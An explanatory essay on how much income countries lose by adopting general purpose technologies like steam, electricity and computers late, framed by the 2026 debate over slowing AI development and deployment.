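# How costly is it for a country to adopt a general purpose technology late?

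## What does it mean for a country to adopt a technology late?

A country adopts a technology late when it starts to use the technology, or comes to use it widely, years after the leading countries. Steam power, electricity and computers reached different countries at very different dates, and economists have used those differences to estimate how much income countries lose by adopting late. The cost matters most for *general purpose technologies*, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them.

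The estimates now bear on a political argument about artificial intelligence (AI). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main rivals, backed the call. President Donald Trump rejected it, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". His reply rests on the *race argument*, which holds that a country that slows its AI alone will fall behind rivals that carry on, and will lose more wealth and power than it could accept.

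The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Chinese state media described the proposal as an American containment strategy, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Even Amodei accepts part of the race argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Much of the disagreement is about how much a country would lose by going more slowly, which depends on what "falling behind" means.

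### General purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard definition of a general purpose technology in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, restate it as three features: the technology spreads to most sectors; it improves over time, which keeps lowering its users' costs; and it makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce.

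Steam power has all three. Steam engines first pumped water out of mines and later drove mills, locomotives and ships. Engineers steadily improved them until they did the same work with much less coal. The engines also led to further inventions such as the steamship, which was made by people who wanted to move goods rather than sell engines. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) uses the term *co-invention* for the new products and working methods that users must devise before they benefit from a technology.

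Electricity spread through American factories even more evenly. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the share of mechanical power that came from electric motors rose very fast between 1899 and 1919 in nearly all of the 15 manufacturing industries they tracked. The price of electricity fell as well. Co-invention took longer. Around 1900, many New England textile mills put an electric motor where the steam engine had been and used it to turn the same shafts that drove the looms. Machines with their own motors became common only after 1915, and they allowed owners to redesign the factory.

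Computers spread less evenly than electricity. The same study covers 62 sectors of the American economy for the computer era. Six of them had more than 5 per cent of their capital in computing equipment and software by 1975, while others made no serious use of it until after 1985. Computers come out ahead on the other two features. Their price fell at least 100 times faster than electricity's, and patents grew much faster too. Firms built new methods around computers, including online sales and software that manages a company's stock, orders and accounts together.

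According to Agrawal and colleagues, a feedback loop sets general purpose technologies apart. Better engines or chips make it worthwhile for users to invent new applications, which give the makers a reason to improve the engines or chips again. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each of the three features to some extent, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

Agrawal and colleagues considered it an open question whether AI is a general purpose technology, but assumed for their analysis that it is. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, judged it likely. The case for continued improvement has since become very strong. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its own successors.

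The gains from earlier general purpose technologies arrived slowly, even in the leading countries. Kishtainy, citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, writes that steam added little to British productivity before 1830 because the industries that used it were still a small part of the economy. In the United States, growth in output per hour fell as electricity arrived in the 1890s and picked up only after 1915. A country that was ten years late with electric motors in 1900 may have lost little by 1910. It could have lost more from the same delay later, once the leading countries had learned how to arrange factories around the motors.

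### Four kinds of lateness

"Falling behind" in a technology can mean at least four things. A country may be late to invent the technology, late to start using it, early to use it but only on a small scale, or late to produce it for others, so that foreign firms sell the equipment and collect the profits. Britain's experience with electricity shows that a country can fall behind in some of these ways without falling behind in all of them.

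Britain was early in inventing electrical technology. Michael Faraday showed in London in 1831 how to generate a current by moving a magnet near a wire, and Joseph Swan demonstrated a light bulb in Newcastle at about the same time as Thomas Edison did in the United States.

Britain was also at most a few months late in first using electric light. Bowers notes in *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry* that a London journal complained in July 1878 that Paris had electric light and London had none. Before the end of that year, British factories, markets and railway stations had installed it. By 1882, when Edison's large central power station opened in New York, several British street lighting companies were supplying private houses.

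Yet Britain went on to use far less electricity than the United States. Hansard (1946), the official record of the British Parliament, gives consumption per person in kilowatt-hours.

| Period | Great Britain | United States | Britain as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925–26 (US: 1926) | 128 | 479 | 27% |
| 1935–36 (US: 1935) | 330 | 630 | 52% |
| 1944–45 (US: 1944) | 692 | 1,477 | 47% |

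The figures exclude power that factories generated for themselves, so the true gap may have been somewhat different. But a country that had lit its railway stations in 1878 used about a quarter as much public electricity per person as the United States almost half a century later. Economists use the term *intensity of use* for how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, compared with the leaders.

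Britain also fell behind as a producer. According to the output figures in *Monograph of the electrical industry*, an interwar survey, Britain produced far less in electrical goods than Germany or the United States.

Canada and Norway used electricity intensively, though neither had led in inventing the technology or selling it to the world. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, electrical output per person in 1932–33, again excluding private plant, was about 1,460 units in Canada and 940 in Norway, against 300 in Britain. Canada and Norway both had rivers and waterfalls that made electricity cheap. Intensity of use is therefore an imperfect measure of late adoption, since a low figure can reflect expensive power or a different mix of industries as well as a slow start.

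Different kinds of lateness cause different losses. A factory gets most of the benefit of electricity whoever made its motors, so a country that is late only in producing the technology mainly loses profits, skilled jobs and perhaps security. Light use hurts ordinary incomes more, because it leaves much of the economy working by older and more expensive methods. Similarly, a country with no leading AI company can still use foreign models in its offices and laboratories, as long as foreign companies and governments allow it to.

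Even the date of first use depends on how it is defined. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in the United States in 1894, when electricity provided about one per cent of the power in the median manufacturing industry. Edison's station had opened twelve years earlier. By the same rule, the computer era starts in 1971, although a mainframe computer had already forecast the winner of the 1952 presidential election. Studies can therefore give quite different lags for the same country, depending on whether they date arrival by the first machine or by common use.

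### Level losses and growth losses

To estimate what a country loses by adopting a technology late, economists need to measure how well its economy turns inputs into output. They usually use *total factor productivity*, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of additional labour and capital. Suppose output grows by 4 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1.5 per cent, and that capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. Extra capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output (a third of 3), and extra labour accounts for another (two thirds of 1.5). The remaining 2 points are growth in total factor productivity.

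A better technology raises that remainder, but so does anything else that the statistics on labour and capital miss, such as better management or a good harvest. The measure can also be misleading about timing. Agrawal and colleagues describe research in which firms' measured productivity fell in the first years after they invested in information technology and rose later, because the firms were at first spending on new methods and training, which the statistics do not count as output. Hospitals that introduced electronic medical records in places with few specialist workers still had substantially higher costs, and little benefit, six years later. A fair estimate of what a country loses by adopting late must therefore subtract the costs of adopting early from the gains.

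The loss can take two forms. A *level loss* leaves income a given percentage lower than it would have been but does not change later growth. A *growth loss* lowers the growth rate, so the percentage gap widens every year. The table compares the two for a country where income per person is $50,000 and would normally grow by 2 per cent a year. The level loss is 5 per cent, and the growth loss is half a percentage point, which cuts growth to 1.5 per cent.

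| Years from now | Income with no loss | Income with the level loss | Income with the growth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $47,500 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $60,950 | $57,900 | $58,030 |
| 30 | $90,570 | $86,040 | $78,150 |
| 60 | $164,050 | $155,850 | $122,160 |

The level loss is larger at first, but the growth loss overtakes it in the eleventh year. After 60 years, slower growth has left the country about 26 per cent poorer than it would have been, while the level loss is still 5 per cent.

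Whether a late country suffers a level loss or a growth loss depends largely on whether its lag is stable. A country that always uses the technology the leaders used five years earlier has a level loss. It is poorer than they are at any given date, but it grows as fast as they do if their growth is steady. If the lag lengthens from five years to ten and then to fifteen, the country has a growth loss. If the lag shortens, the country grows faster than the leaders for a time by taking up technology that already exists elsewhere, which economists call *catch-up*. Lateness could ruin a rich country only if it caused a lasting growth loss or a level loss many times larger than the 5 per cent in the example.

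### Slower development and slower deployment

Proposals to slow AI differ in what they would slow. A *development slowdown* means deliberately slowing work on new and more capable AI systems while existing ones stay in use. Its advocates call it "pacing". A *deployment slowdown* means deliberately slowing the adoption of existing AI systems in the economy or government. Either is *unilateral* if one country slows without a matching commitment from its rivals.

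Amodei's plan is to slow AI development, though he says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had done so. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators whether or not other companies did. Limits on the rate of progress, however, would depend on agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Critics often mistakenly respond as if the plan were for the United States to slow down alone.

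Other recent proposals also target the development of AI. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments together slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI (Quartz, 2026). A July letter signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the means to pace development, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

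Deployment slowdowns have attracted less attention, but the US government imposed one in June 2026. It banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it was concerned that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. Customers lost access to existing systems, and *AI #173*, an issue of an AI newsletter, described the episode as a "pause in the deployment of frontier AI capabilities". Garekar notes that officials had to rely on export control law because the country has no laws specific to AI safety.

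Slowdowns in AI development and deployment affect each other. A model must be built before anyone can deploy it, and a country that uses little AI gives its developers less revenue and fewer lessons from practice, which weakens the feedback loop between makers and users. But the two slowdowns cause different kinds of lateness. A deployment slowdown makes a country late to use AI, or a light user of it, while a development slowdown makes it late to invent and possibly late to produce for others.

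Most of the historical data measure how countries used a technology, such as when it arrived, how much electricity people consumed, or what share of factory power came from motors. Most proposals to slow AI, however, are about its development. Evidence about late users of steam, electricity and computers applies fairly directly to slowing AI's deployment. It applies to slowing development only to the extent that slower progress in a country's laboratories makes it use AI later or less, which depends on whether it can buy or copy what its rivals build.

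## How late have countries been?

Most countries have taken up major technologies decades after their invention. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that the delay averaged 45 years over the past two centuries. Delays have been much shorter for recent technologies, and personal computers reached most countries within a few years of each other. Countries now differ more in how much they use a technology than in when it arrives.

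### The dataset

The estimates are based on the Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which covers over 100 technologies in more than 150 countries since 1800 (Comin and Hobijn, 2009, *The CHAT Dataset*). The dataset has many gaps, especially for poor countries.

Earlier researchers usually measured the spread of a technology by the share of potential users who had adopted it. Zvi Griliches, for example, tracked the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed. Such shares normally follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again as the last users join. Comin and Mestieri (2014) point out in *Technology Diffusion* that these shares require detailed surveys of firms or farms, which are hard to assemble for many countries, and that they don't distinguish a company where one worker uses a computer from one where everyone does.

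CHAT mostly contains national totals instead, such as the number of telephones, the tons of steel made in a particular type of furnace, or the kilowatt-hours of electricity produced. Researchers divide these by population or by the size of the economy. The result depends on both how many people use a technology and how much each of them uses it. Card payments per person, for example, equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the number of payments each cardholder makes. Totals are easier to find than surveys, but they don't distinguish a late start from light use. Britain used electricity early but lightly, so it would have looked like a late adopter on such a measure.

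### Usage lags

Gaps in the use of technologies measured in different units, such as tons of steel and numbers of telephones, can be compared by converting them into years. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) defines the *usage lag* as the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as a given country does now. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, so its usage lag was 41 years. Spain had as many personal computers per person in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, a lag of 13 years.

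The 2006 paper covers ten technologies in 185 countries, and many of the lags are very long. In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data on cars had no more cars per person than the United States had in 1908, the year Ford sold the first Model T. Countries that were more than 50 years behind in electricity in 1970 produced too little to keep one 60-watt bulb per person lit. Lags in newer technologies were shorter, partly because those technologies had existed for less time. Even so, in the early 2000s a third of countries had fewer personal computers per person than the United States had in 1981, the year IBM introduced its first.

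Countries that were late with one technology tended to be late with others. Those furthest behind in electricity in 1950 were generally furthest behind in personal computers in 2002. Ireland, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea were the main exceptions. South Korea was 48 years behind the United States in electricity in 1950 but only two years behind in computers in 2002.

If a country uses less of a technology than the earliest American records show, researchers can give only a minimum usage lag. The United States is also not always the leader. In 2000, 28 of 145 countries used mobile phones more intensively than it did.

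The lag also depends on how fast American use was growing. Suppose a country always uses half as much electricity per person as the United States. If American use doubles every ten years, the country is ten years behind. If American growth slows to 2 per cent a year, doubling takes 35 years, and the country eventually falls 35 years behind while still using half as much. Comin and Mestieri report that the average usage lag for electricity rose from 46 years in 1950 to 58 in 1990. Slower growth in American use may help to explain this rise, though the later average also covers more countries.

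### Adoption lags

The *adoption lag* is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn infer the date of arrival from how quickly growth in the technology's use slows down, rather than looking up when each country got its first machine. The 2008 draft of their paper describes the method in detail.

They treat a technology as a stream of versions, each a little better than the last. A country that has just taken up steamships has only a few kinds, so each new kind adds a lot to what its fleet can do. Once it has many kinds, another adds little. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly, and a country whose curve is still steep probably started recently. The equation is:

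m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)] + ε

Here m is the logarithm of the country's use of the technology in year t, y is the logarithm of national output, and y − l is the logarithm of output per person. T is the year the technology arrived, and ε is the error. The two output terms account for richer countries buying more of most things but also paying higher wages to produce them. The numbers 0.3 and 0.7 come from American data on firms' mark-ups and labour's share of income.

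Apart from its effect on the overall level, β₁, the arrival date matters only through the term ln(t − T). That logarithm rises by about 0.1 in the tenth year after arrival and by only 0.02 in the fiftieth. The estimation then has four steps:

1. Fit the equation to the United States, which gives an American arrival date and values for the trend, β₂, and the curvature, β₃. Comin and Hobijn start there because they consider the American data the most reliable.
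2. Keep β₂ and β₃ fixed for every other country with more than ten years of data, and find the level, β₁, and the arrival date, T, that fit its figures best.
3. Subtract the year of invention from T to get the adoption lag.
4. Discard lags that are impossible or too imprecise.

Comin and Hobijn illustrate the method with the tonnage of steam and motor merchant ships. They date the invention to 1788, the year of the first American patent for a steamboat. The American curve was already fairly flat early in the records, which implies an early start. Argentina's curve was steeper in most years, and Japan's was steeper still.

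| Country | Estimated arrival | Years after invention | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1813 | 25 | 0 |
| Argentina | 1868 | 80 | 55 |
| Japan | 1901 | 113 | 88 |
| Nigeria | 1959 | 171 | 146 |

The last column shows the *relative lag*, the number of years by which a country trails the leading country. It matters more for the race argument than the adoption lag, which averages 45 years but is counted from invention and so includes the time the leaders took to adopt.

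Japan had more tonnage than Argentina despite its later estimated arrival date. In the equation, the extra tonnage raises Japan's level, β₁, without changing its arrival date, so the method can separate late arrival from light use. But the equation explains only 14 per cent of the variation in Japan's tonnage, against 85 per cent or more for the other three countries, because Japan lost almost its entire merchant fleet in the Second World War. A fleet recovering from such a loss grows steeply, much as a new one does, so the estimated arrival date of 1901 may be too late.

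### How far to trust the estimates

Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs. In 394 of them, nearly a third, the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. They discarded those estimates as implausible, dropped about 50 others as too imprecise, and kept 836.

They give three main reasons for the impossible dates. Some countries' figures are so noisy that the procedure fits only the flat part of the curve and places the start far in the past. In other countries, including some in Africa that went through decolonisation or civil war, use kept accelerating, which the model does not allow. And some records begin so long after the technology arrived that they cover little of the curve.

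Gaps in the data may make poor countries look less late than they were. Poor countries often lack usable estimates for older technologies, which spread most slowly, so their averages draw more on newer ones. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge this bias.

The method also assumes that a given technology follows the same basic curve everywhere. Comin and Mestieri report that when Comin and Hobijn let the curvature differ between countries, they found no statistically significant difference for 69 per cent of the pairs. The assumption failed for the other 31 per cent, and the test could easily miss real differences in short or noisy records. Telegraphs and passenger railways were a particular problem. American use of both eventually declined, so the American trend fits badly in countries where use had not declined.

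Another assumption is that the lag stays constant, so a country gets the newest steamships with the same delay as the first ones. If the delay changes over time, the estimate mainly reflects the years just after arrival. Comin and Hobijn tested the procedure on artificial data that followed their model, and it recovered the true lags to within about two weeks on average. The procedure therefore works well if the model is right, but real countries often depart from it. An average over hundreds of estimates is more trustworthy than a single date such as 1901 for Japan.

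The 836 estimated lags in the 2008 draft had a mean of 47 years, slightly above the published figure, and a median of 35. A minority of very long lags pulled up the mean. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation, three times the share explained by differences between countries (18 per cent). Another 11 per cent was attributable to the two jointly, and 17 per cent remained unexplained.

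Countries also adopted newer technologies with less delay. The average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology appeared. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

### Lags for 31 technologies

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, updated these estimates in 2026. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries. It adds electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network to older technologies from CHAT. They estimate an average adoption lag of 41 years. Differences between technologies again account for more of the variation in lags than differences between countries, at 44 per cent against 14 per cent.

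The table gives a selection of their results. The range leaves out the fastest tenth and the slowest tenth of countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Mean lag (years) | Range (years) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles for spinning | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 | 25 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 to 122 | 38 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 | 73 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 | 60 |
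| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 | 35 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 | 21 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 | 63 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 | 32 |

The figure for 4G is negative because the researchers, like Comin and Hobijn, accept estimated arrival dates up to ten years before the technology was invented. This allows for statistical error, but it also means differences of a year or two between countries are not reliable.

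The range of adoption lags is often more informative than the mean because it shows how far some countries were behind others. The range is 52 years for electricity and six years for personal computers. Electric cars have a long mean lag but almost no range, because the study dates their invention to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and nearly every country in the sample appears to have adopted them around 2010. Even the 2010 date is doubtful, since the study's records for electric cars begin that year.

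Most of the 31 technologies are not general purpose technologies. Electricity, personal computers and the internet are the most relevant to AI, and all three follow the trend towards shorter lags.

The data are broader than before but not much cleaner. Fink and colleagues kept only 57 per cent of their estimates (1,275 of 2,233), a smaller share than in the earlier work. The data also cover rich countries much better, with about 30 technologies for each of the 17 advanced economies and about 12 for each African country.

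### Arrival and intensity of use

Poor countries have closed most of the gap in arrival dates. On Fink and colleagues' trend lines, a typical technology from 1820 took about 39 years to reach advanced economies and 94 to reach developing ones. For a technology from 1900, the figures are 23 and 35 years. The lines meet at about 13 years for technologies from around 1980. They are too simple to extend much further, because they would soon show developing countries receiving every new technology first. Generative AI spread abroad even faster; the American share of worldwide traffic fell from over 70 per cent at launch to about 25 per cent within a month.

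In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries converged over two centuries, while the long-run intensity of use moved apart. Their measure of intensity, taken from the level of the diffusion curve, shows how much less a country uses a technology than its income and the technology's arrival date would predict.

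Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. The true figure may be lower, because the average used to calculate it seems to include the advanced economies themselves, and one of the study's regressions gives 44 per cent. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap was wider for newer ones. Relative use in developing economies fell by 0.29 per cent for each later year of invention, so it was about a quarter lower for a technology invented a century later.

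After 1990 the trend appears to reverse. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap in intensity as first widening and now narrowing. But the estimates for this period come from only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. The researchers measured these by how many people lived within reach of a signal, not how many used the networks. They kept 98 of 251 estimates, and only 15 of the 98 were for advanced economies.

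Poorer countries use mobile networks heavily, but that does not show that they will use other new technologies as intensively. The sample is also too small to settle recent trends in arrival dates. After 1990, lags seem to have fallen faster in advanced economies than in developing ones, but the figure for advanced economies is based on 12 observations, and Fink and colleagues advise caution.

A country can receive a technology on time and still be late in using it, as many were with personal computers. Most countries in the 2026 study adopted them between about 1984 and 1990, but in 2002 people and firms in many countries still had few of them. Across a larger group of 127 countries, the average usage lag for personal computers that year was 18 years, according to Comin and Mestieri.

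This kind of lateness may last longest in production. *Technology and Development*, a working paper from the Center for Global Development that updates the CHAT data, found that countries have converged strongly in their use of consumer technologies, but more slowly and only partially in their use of production technologies. A country can therefore have widespread mobile phones while many of its farms and factories still use older methods.

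## What does a year of delay cost in income?

A country that adopts every technology late, and stays late, loses about 2 per cent of its income for each year of delay. Comin and Hobijn get this figure by using a simple formula to convert their estimated adoption lags into income. It is much too high for a country that is late with only one technology. The best estimates for steam, electricity and computers imply that a country five years late with one of them would have lost about seven to sixteen months' output in total, spread over several decades.

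### The income formula

Suppose total factor productivity in the leading country grows at an annual rate g, and another country adopts the same technologies L years later. The late country's productivity today equals the leader's productivity L years ago, so it is lower by about g times L. With the same amount of capital, its income would be lower by the same proportion.

But the late country will also have less capital. Its people have less income to save, and its firms have less reason to invest, so in the long run capital falls in proportion to output. Let α be the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Each 1 per cent fall in capital lowers output by α per cent. The income gap is therefore the direct loss plus α times the gap itself:

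gap = gL + α × gap

Solving for the gap gives the formula:

ln(leader's income ÷ late country's income) = [g ÷ (1 − α)] × L

Income here means income per person, and L is the relative lag. Comin and Hobijn set α at 0.3 and g at 1.4 per cent, the growth rate of total factor productivity in American private business after the Second World War. Dividing g by 1 − α, which is 0.7, shows that each year of lag lowers income by about 2 per cent. A lag of ten years produces a logarithmic gap of 0.2, which makes income 18 per cent lower, and a lag of 50 years makes it 63 per cent lower.

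In this model, 2 per cent is also the rate at which the leader's income grows. A country ten years behind has the income that the leader had ten years ago, so each year of delay lowers its income by a year's growth. A country that had just fallen a year behind would lose about 1.4 per cent of its income at first, and the rest of the 2 per cent as its capital stock adjusted.

### The one-quarter estimate

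Comin and Hobijn used the formula to estimate how much of the income differences between countries comes from adoption lags. They estimated an average lag for each of 123 countries, adjusting for having data on different technologies in different countries. They then multiplied each country's lag relative to the United States by 2 per cent to predict its income gap, and compared this with the actual gap.

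The predicted gaps were much smaller than the actual gaps. A line through the 123 points had a slope of about 0.25, so the predicted gap, measured in logarithms, grew about a quarter as much as the actual one. If one country was ten times as rich as another, their lags would typically predict that it was 1.8 times as rich. This slope is the basis for the claim, repeated in the published version, that lags account for at least a quarter of income differences.

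The correlation between predicted and actual income gaps was 0.51. Together with the slope, this implies that the predicted gaps were only about half as spread out as the actual ones, and that each extra year of lag was associated with about 2 per cent less income, very close to the formula's figure. Lags leave most of the income gap unexplained because they vary too little between countries, not because the loss associated with each year is smaller than the formula predicts.

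Among rich countries alone the slope was about 1, so differences in lags were large enough to account for nearly all of the differences in income. Comin and Hobijn think the result for poor countries is too low, because missing data on older technologies make those countries seem to have adopted them earlier than they did, which is why they say "at least" a quarter. The rich-country result better fits the countries now competing over AI, but rich countries have similar incomes, so a few inaccurate estimates could change the slope considerably.

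Both results depend on the 15 technologies in the sample being typical of all the technologies a country uses. They also assume that adopting technologies late makes countries poor, but countries may instead adopt them late because they are poor.

### The widening gap since 1820

The formula compares countries at one date and leaves out intensity of use. Comin and Mestieri included intensity and simulated how incomes changed over two centuries. They compared 17 "Western" countries, including Japan, with the rest of the world. The average Western income rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, which they describe as a 3.9-fold widening of the gap.

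In Comin and Mestieri's simulation, the technological frontier advances slowly until 1765, the year they give for James Watt's steam engine, and then fast enough to raise incomes by 2 per cent a year. Each group of countries adopts new technologies with the lags and intensity of use that they estimated from data on 25 technologies. They did not adjust these estimates to match the history of incomes, so comparing the simulated incomes with actual ones tests the model.

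The simulated gap widened 2.95-fold between 1820 and 2000, about three quarters of the actual multiple. Comin and Mestieri also ran the simulation without one or both of the trends.

| Scenario | Widening of the income gap by 2000 |
|---|---|
| Lags and intensity of use both stay at their early levels | 2.1-fold |
| Lags converge, intensity of use stays the same | Almost none |
| Intensity of use diverges, lags stay the same | 3.5-fold |
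| Lags converge and intensity of use diverges | 2.95-fold |
| Actual incomes | 3.9-fold |

The first row shows that long lags became far more costly once incomes in the leading countries began to grow faster. Around 1820, new technologies reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones. When incomes in the leading countries grew by 0.2 per cent a year, as they did before the Industrial Revolution, a lag of that length cost about 8 per cent of income. At 2 per cent a year, the same lag costs 57 per cent. Any estimate of the cost of adopting AI late therefore depends on how fast incomes in the leading countries grow.

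Lags had their largest effect in the nineteenth century. By 1900 the simulated gap had widened by 32 per cent, and by 16 per cent when the simulation included only the lags, so lags and intensity of use each contributed about half. In the twentieth century lags shrank fastest in non-Western countries. This would have almost closed the extra gap by 2000 if those countries' intensity of use had not fallen further behind.

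The simulation is least accurate for the period in which lags matter most. Between 1820 and 1913, Western incomes grew by 1.21 per cent a year in the historical data, but by only 0.80 per cent in the simulation. The overall result is still fairly robust, since the income gap widens by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.3 under different assumptions about demand, the sources of growth and the timing of the Industrial Revolution.

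"Intensity of use" also reflects many different obstacles. A country might use few cars for its income because it taxes them heavily, has bad roads or lacks banks that will lend to buyers. Comin and Mestieri measure the combined effect of such obstacles and do not try to explain why it grew. Their simulation supports the view that since 1900 light use has cost poor countries more income than late arrival, but it doesn't show that late arrival causes light use.

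### One late technology

The figure of 2 per cent a year applies to a country that is late with everything, including engines, medicines, seeds, accounting methods and all later improvements to them, and that never catches up. Comin and Hobijn treat the effect of any single technology on a country's total factor productivity as negligible. A general purpose technology has a larger effect than most technologies, but it is only one source of growth.

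Suppose that a single technology eventually raises a country's output by 10 per cent, and that the gain follows an S-shaped path. A late country follows the same path but starts five years after the leader.

On a graph, the late country's curve is the leader's curve moved five years to the right. The total loss is the area between the two. At every height from 0 to 10 per cent the curves are five years apart, so the area is 10 per cent times five years. If f(t) is the leader's gain in year t, then:

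total loss = ∫ [f(t) − f(t − 5)] dt = 10% × 5 years = 50% of one year's output

A country that adopts the technology a year late loses half a year's output in total before it catches up. The loss is the same whether the technology spreads quickly or slowly. This estimate leaves out growth in the rest of the economy, which would make later losses larger, and discounting, which would make them count for less today. These two effects cancel out if the discount rate equals the growth rate.

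The speed of the spread does affect the size of the gap at its widest. In any year, the gap equals whatever the leader gained over the previous five years, so it peaks when the leader is gaining fastest. For a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve and a delay of L years, the peak is:

peak gap = 10% × tanh(1.1 × L ÷ T)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and T is the number of years the leader's gain takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final size. The table shows the results for a five-year delay, as a percentage of what output would be without the technology.

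| Years for the gain to go from 10% to 90% complete | Peak gap | Gap 20 years after the peak | Total loss (share of one year's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 50% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 10 | 5.0% | Under 0.01% | 50% |
| 5 | 8.0% | Under 0.01% | 50% |

If a technology spreads over 30 years, roughly as electric motors did in American factories, the late country is never more than 1.8 per cent behind in income. If it spreads within five years, the late country is briefly 8 per cent behind but recovers sooner. Comin and Hobijn's formula implies that a country five years late in adopting every technology loses 9.5 per cent of its income every year. Over 30 years, that adds up to almost three years' income.

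The two calculations are consistent, because the formula's large permanent loss is the sum of many small temporary losses, one from each technology adopted late. Suppose that a new technology worth 10 per cent of output arrives every five years, which makes income grow by about 2 per cent a year. A country that adopts each one five years late loses half a year's output each time. Since this happens every five years, it loses 10 per cent of its income for as long as it stays late.

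The single-technology result depends on the late country eventually getting the full benefit. If its gain levelled off at 8 per cent instead of 10, it would lose 2 per cent of output every year from then on, and within 25 years these losses would add up to as much as the entire cost of the delay. Comin and Mestieri's results on intensity of use suggest that such a lasting shortfall is a serious possibility for poor countries.

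The 10 per cent must also include gains from the further inventions that the technology prompts, since a country that gets electric motors late will also redesign its factories late. Some technologies may raise the growth rate of output as well as its level. *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered mainly because it brought a new way of inventing things, and that AI may do the same by making research more productive. The leader's gain would then have no fixed limit, and the calculation above would understate the cost of delay.

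### Steam

The 10 per cent in the example is only an illustration. Estimates for actual technologies come from *growth accounting*, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) adds up two contributions that steam made to this growth in Britain. One comes from the increase in steam engines and railways per worker, weighted by the share of national income they earned for their owners. The other comes from improvements in the engines and railways, which made power and transport cheaper.

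For example, he calculates the second contribution for factory and mine engines from the fall in the annual cost of one horsepower, from £7.90 in 1870 to £4.00 in 1910 in constant prices. Britain was using about 9.7 million horsepower by 1910, so the lower cost saved it about £38 million a year, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over 40 years, this comes to about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

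The next table gives Crafts's totals for engines and railways together. The gap in any year equals the leader's gain over the previous five years, so the last column multiplies each yearly figure by five.

| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker (percentage points a year) | Gap for a country five years late |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.05% |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
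| 1830–50 | 0.20 | 1.0% |
| 1850–70 | 0.38 | 1.9% |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 1.1% |

A country five years behind Britain in steam would have lost little income before 1830. Steam was still expensive, and in 1830 water wheels supplied as much power in Britain as steam engines did. Steam power in a Manchester textile mill cost as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but they weren't worthwhile for textile mills until an improved boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Between 1850 and 1870, railways contributed 0.26 of the 0.38 points, more than all other steam engines combined.

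The yearly contributions add up to a gain of about 21 per cent by 1910. A five-year delay would therefore have cost about 105 per cent of one year's output, spread over a century and a half.

### Electricity and computers

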